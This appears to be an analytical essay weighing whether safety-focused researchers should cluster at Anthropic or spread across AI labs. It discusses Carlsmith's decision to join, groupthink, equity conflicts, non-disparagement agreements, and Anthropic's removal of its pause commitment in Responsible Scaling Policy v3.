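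In the essay, Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought his new employer, Anthropic, had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. One commenter said the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused him of straining to justify taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the arguments differently. When the critic checked the votes, readers disagreed with the criticism by 16 to three, but they also disagreed with the essay by six to three.

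Carlsmith can consistently believe that AI companies are extremely dangerous and that one of them will be slightly less dangerous with him in it. The critic's better point was that he could do more good working for an international treaty, as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about what he could achieve elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking. Readers therefore can't judge the most important comparison, between his work at an AI company and what he could do elsewhere.

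His main reason also applies to very few people. A researcher who would do much the same work at any lab can't use it to justify joining the largest group.

### When colleagues share the same mistakes

A lab that hires people because they worry about AI will get many who have read the same papers and have the same friends. When they agree, each may treat the others' agreement as further evidence that they are right. If 100 people trust a safety plan, but 90 trust it only because the other ten do, the plan has had at most ten independent checks.

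Carlsmith had heard that Anthropic suffered from groupthink, and that its staff were overconfident about how far it would put safety ahead of commercial incentives. He found this hard to assess from outside. One employee who joined the discussion of his essay said that his social circle, his high-status job and the appeal of being in the know all put pressure on his judgement. These are impressions, and nobody has measured whether Anthropic's researchers make more shared mistakes than those at other labs.

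Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, compared its staff with OpenAI's. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", Fortune (2026) reported. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were locked in a race. If he is right, a company can add to the danger even when its staff understand it.

Separate teams can catch some of each other's mistakes, but spreading out would do less to correct beliefs the whole field shares, since safety researchers at rival labs read the same forums. At a company that dismisses AI risk, a small team might also drift towards its colleagues' views. Carlsmith's precautions would work at any lab. He published his main views before he joined and planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with them.

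### Criticising an employer and friends

Carlsmith settled what he could say in public before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected informal pressure, and said he would see being unable to write what he wanted as a strong reason to leave. A less prominent recruit might not get such generous terms.

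Like OpenAI, Anthropic once had secret agreements that stopped people from criticising it. It has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of*, a post critical of the company, cites former employees who say that the clauses were explicit and that at least one attempt to resist them failed. Moving researchers between labs would not free them from such agreements, because every lab has secrets to protect and can ask its staff to sign similar ones.

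Friendship can keep people from speaking out even when they have signed no agreement. The best evidence of this is in Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic wants outside reviewers with no connections that could bias them or appear to. Karnofsky says such reviewers may be hard to find because many Anthropic employees share social circles with AI safety researchers elsewhere and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

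Spreading safety staff across labs would make finding impartial reviewers easier. Suppose there are three labs and 30 qualified reviewers, each with close friends at one lab. If all those friends work at Anthropic, nobody can review it impartially, though all 30 could review either of the others. If the friends are divided evenly among the labs, each lab has 20 impartial reviewers. But if spreading out left most reviewers with friends at all three labs, it would make the problem worse.

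### Shares and donations

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if she recommended a delay that cut the share price by a tenth. This could affect her advice without her noticing.

A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable holding Anthropic shares when his work could lead him to conclude that the company should stop training or releasing a model. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, and that a decision such as dropping out of the race could cost employees a lot of money. He planned to keep the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and to reconsider later. An Anthropic employee said he hardly noticed his shares affecting him when he argued for things that would cost the company money. Someone else answered that people are often unaware of what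 influences them, but neither had evidence beyond introspection.

Another commenter saw an advantage in holding shares. An employee who asks colleagues to accept a loss may be more persuasive if she will lose money too, though the public might still doubt her motives.

A researcher who moved to another lab would usually just exchange one company's shares for another's. Paying safety staff entirely in cash would address the conflict of interest more directly. Carlsmith pointed out that if this meant they earned less than other staff, some good researchers might choose to work on making models more capable instead.

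Concentrating safety staff at one lab also risks making the charities they fund dependent on that company's share price. According to one employee, Anthropic matches early employees' gifts of shares three to one, on up to half of their holdings, and later employees' gifts one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee who gave away $1 million in shares would therefore direct $4 million to charity, but only $2 million if the share price halved first. If much of the money for AI safety came from one lab's staff, safety non-profits would have a reason to want that lab to prosper. Donors at several labs would make these non-profits less dependent on any one company, but no less dependent on the AI industry.

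### Prestige, and who is left outside

People new to AI safety can't easily tell which team does the best work, so many follow respected researchers to a lab, even when those researchers joined for reasons that don't apply to newcomers.

A reputation for safety has helped Anthropic recruit. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reprints an exchange in which Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, was asked whether the company's policy had attracted people who cared about safety. He said it had "definitely played some role", but that talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered significantly more. Anthropic now competes at that frontier, so some people who joined for that reason may feel misled.

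People can also crowd into fashionable work outside the labs. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, claimed that testing models for dangerous abilities, at METR and similar organisations, had become the most prestigious work in AI safety. He guessed that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and money had moved to plans based on such tests. Someone from METR replied that only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another commenter named 14 METR staff who had been part of the field for years. They disagreed partly about whom to count, but the exchange shows that a preference for several labs would not stop newcomers from following the crowd.

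Governments and non-profits lose expertise when people take jobs at the labs, as Open Philanthropy did when Carlsmith left. Spreading researchers over several labs would not prevent this. If 120 of 150 experts work at labs, 30 are left for everyone else, whether the 120 are at one lab or divided among three. If people decided that each of the three labs needed at least 50 experts, none would be left outside the labs. Someone who worries about governments' lack of expertise should therefore consider working for a government, regardless of which lab seems to need her most.

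### Lending the company their reputation

Outsiders who can't inspect a lab may judge it by who works there. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would suggest he endorsed its conduct more than he did. He wrote his essay partly to correct that impression, and said he disagreed with some of the company's past behaviour and stated views. But he admitted that his choice carried some information, because he would feel less comfortable working at some of Anthropic's competitors.

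If ten respected researchers join a company for ten personal reasons, an investor or an official may still see ten endorsements. A long essay explaining those reasons can correct this impression only for those who read it. Anthropic employees have also vouched for the company directly. Ruben Bloom, quoted by thezvi, recalled that in 2022 some of them reassured him that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. He said they later pointed to its responsible scaling policy, and he felt that both assurances had failed.

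If these researchers spread out, no single company's reputation would benefit as much from employing them, but careless companies would benefit more. A lab with a poor record could point to a respected recruit as proof that it had improved. That might be acceptable if she had real power to change its products, but not if the lab mainly wanted to use her reputation.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

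Researchers who gather at one lab depend on that lab keeping its promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger protections against misuse and theft if a model could, for example, help someone make biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

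Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, and to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

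- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that it was high.
- The US government had become more interested in competition and growth than in AI safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

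Karnofsky, who led the revision, added that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff decided that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds, the company would have to pause or slow down, so they felt great pressure to conclude that it had not, though he didn't think they had made any unreasonable decisions. He also thought that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. One commenter was astonished that so few critics had mentioned Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to one of its founders.

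Several critics accepted that the old policy was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had described it. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to back out. He agreed that Anthropic should abandon the policy, but thought it should be held to account for breaking its word. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few details of who had promised what to whom. thezvi credited Anthropic with admitting the change early, but argued that the change would still make any lab's future promises harder to trust.

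The policy had also changed before. In May 2025, a journalist reported in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises when it released Claude 4 Opus. Six months later, Carlsmith noted that Anthropic had narrowed its protections against theft so that they no longer covered theft by some of its own employees. He thought this might have been reasonable, but that such changes showed the limits of voluntary policies. *Safety Conscious Researchers should leave Anthropic* (Deogin, 2025), the April Fools' post about founding a safer lab, had joked that its leaders could escape their own policy "if they judge the race to be too competitive".

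There is little public evidence that Anthropic's own staff opposed version 3.0. Karnofsky reported "a fair amount of discussion" inside the company about whether published goals would be as powerful as the old commitments. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version, though he thought the new one was better. He also admitted that he and many other employees had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound so firm. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team, resigned publicly in early 2026, and some people linked this to changes in the policy. But The South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* points out that his letter made no concrete allegation.

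Anthropic's many safety-minded employees did not prevent the pledge's removal, and one of them led the effort to drop it because he thought this would reduce risk. They may have changed their minds for good reasons. But the false confidence that Thomas described had spread through much of the staff, as someone worried about groupthink would expect.

Spreading researchers across labs would probably not have saved the pledge either. Spreading out protects the field against problems at a single company, such as a bad chief executive or the loss of a computing contract. But Anthropic said it dropped the pledge mostly because of competition and weak regulation, which affect every lab, and its main rivals have weakened their own pledges too. A researcher who had joined one of them instead would have faced the same pressure.

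People who choose Anthropic because of its policy will also have to keep checking it for changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July. A revision doesn't necessarily weaken the policy, but a promise that a company can change so often is a poor reason to commit a career to that company.

### Do other labs copy the best one?

Anthropic's defenders can reply with Amodei's "race to the top" argument. If rivals copy the practices that Anthropic's safety-minded staff develop, that benefit might outweigh the drawbacks of gathering them at one lab.

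Published safety policies are the best example of a practice that spread. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first. California, New York and the EU later began requiring developers of the most capable models to publish such policies. Anthropic has an interest in claiming the credit, but GovAI also says the companies' policies were a foundation for these laws.

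Several organizations contributed to this success. Karnofsky developed and promoted the basic idea with METR, a non-profit, in 2023, more than a year before he joined Anthropic full-time. One company showed that the practice could work, and people at other companies wrote their own versions.

The promise to stop without adequate safeguards did not last in the same way, and Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier lab would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. He also thought no law had come close to requiring a pause in particular circumstances. One commenter disagreed, pointing to the EU's code of practice, under which a company should proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. That is a real condition, but the company makes much of the judgement.

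Rivals are probably more willing to copy a safety policy than a pause because a company can publish a policy without delaying a product, whereas a pause may let competitors overtake it. Karnofsky said that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do, and that they care a great deal about whether a practice slows the industry down. A large safety team at one lab can therefore help everyone by making safeguards less burdensome. It is much less likely to persuade rivals to copy a sacrifice, and if they do watch what Anthropic does, they may also copy it when it backs away from safety commitments.

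Even a cheap safeguard needs competent people at the lab that copies it. Anthropic built filters that read users' requests and Claude's answers, and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks that without something like its policy, the company would not have made these defences so hard to get around. Some other companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. But someone at each company has to fit the filters into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests are blocked, and decide who gets an exemption. Karnofsky describes this as work for many teams, some of which have other priorities or disagree about what is dangerous.

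He now expects good practices to start with employees who believe in them and then spread as other companies try to match the results that outsiders can see. A company can match a published report without doing the work behind it, so it matters whether anyone there would notice the difference. A company can find such people by hiring from the lab that developed the practice. According to VKTR's *A World in Peril*, OpenAI hired Anthropic safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro as its head of preparedness in February 2026. If enough of the people Anthropic trains are willing to leave for jobs like that, gathering there for a few years may help other labs too.
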